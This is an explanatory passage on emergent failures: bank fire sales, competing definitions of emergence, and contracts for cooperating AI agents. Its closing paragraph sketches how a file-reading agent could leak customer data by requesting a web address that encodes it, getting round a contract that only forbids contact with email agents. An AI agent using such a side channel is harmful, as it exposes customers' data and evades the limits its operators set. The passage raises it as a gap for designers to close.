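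If only one small bank sells, the price barely changes and the bank is within its limit again. But if many identical banks hold the same assets, and every unit that each of them sells lowers the price by 0.1 per cent, their sales push the price down again and they all have to sell more.

| Round | Price fall | Each bank's assets after the fall | Equity | Assets it must sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
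| 1 | 1.00% | 99.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 0.90% | 89.2 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 81.3 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.54% | 75.5 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

By the time the sales end, the price has fallen by about 4 per cent, and each bank has assets of 65 and equity of 6.5. If each unit sold lowered the price by 0.2 per cent, each bank's equity would end at about 1.4. Every bank follows the rule throughout, and the rule causes most of the loss.

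Economists call such forced selling a fire sale. The example leaves out investors who buy when prices are low, so it exaggerates the danger in a calm market. But Tobias Adrian and Hyun Song Shin found in 2010 that US investment banks did tend to reduce leverage when their assets shrank. In 2015, Robin Greenwood, Augustin Landier and David Thesmar published a model of how fire sales spread losses among banks that hold the same assets.

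A contract could let each bank assume that the others will sell little if it promises to sell little itself. But a bank that is already at its leverage limit can't keep this promise, because after a 1 per cent fall in the price it must either sell 9 units or exceed the limit. Banks can keep the promise only if they are far enough below their limits before the price falls. With assets of 80 and equity of 10, a bank can absorb a fall of almost 2.8 per cent without selling anything, but in normal times it holds 20 units less than it would at the limit.

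Regulators can also relax the limit when prices fall. Basel III, the international banking standard introduced after the 2008 crisis, includes a reserve of extra capital that authorities can let banks use in a downturn. The obligation then varies with the state of the market, so someone has to observe that state and tell the banks.

### What does it mean to call a failure emergent?

People often call such failures emergent, but they use the word in different ways. In a later paper on secure systems, Aris Zakinthinos and Stewart Lee called a property emergent if the whole system has it but not all its components do. Under this definition, emergent properties can be good or bad. For example, fair access to college is emergent when each of two colleges admits only one of the applicants.

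In 2009, Jennifer Black and Philip Koopman, who studied safety in cars, defined a safety goal as emergent if goals for the subsystems can't fully replace it, although they may cover part of it. By this definition, even an ordinary spending cap is emergent, because no fixed quotas allow exactly the same spending as the cap. The term therefore doesn't imply that the failure is mysterious or hard to predict.

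Spera calls a capability emergent if an agent can reach it only through a rule with several preconditions. In Spera's example of a travel assistant, comparing prices requires a customer profile, a flight search and a hotel search, so it is emergent even if a single agent does everything.

Black and Koopman's definition is the most useful for designing obligations because it distinguishes a goal that we can't divide exactly from one that we can't protect at all. The company can prevent the email leak by keeping its two agents apart, and the agent with the random key can keep that key private. Once a contract specifies these interactions, agents that follow it can't cause those failures.

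Stating an interaction isn't enough if no agent can control it. The employer could assume that equally qualified people are equally likely to have a free advertising slot. But the goods company can't guarantee this without knowing who is qualified for the job, unless it gives up choosing when to bid. The forecasting models can't guarantee that their forecasts will total 1 unless they communicate or stop forecasting.

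A contract also covers only the interactions that someone thought to include. Suppose the file reader's contract forbids contact with any agent that can send email, but the file reader can open web pages. It could request a web address that contains customer data, and whoever runs the site would receive that data. The data would leave the company even if both agents kept their contracts.
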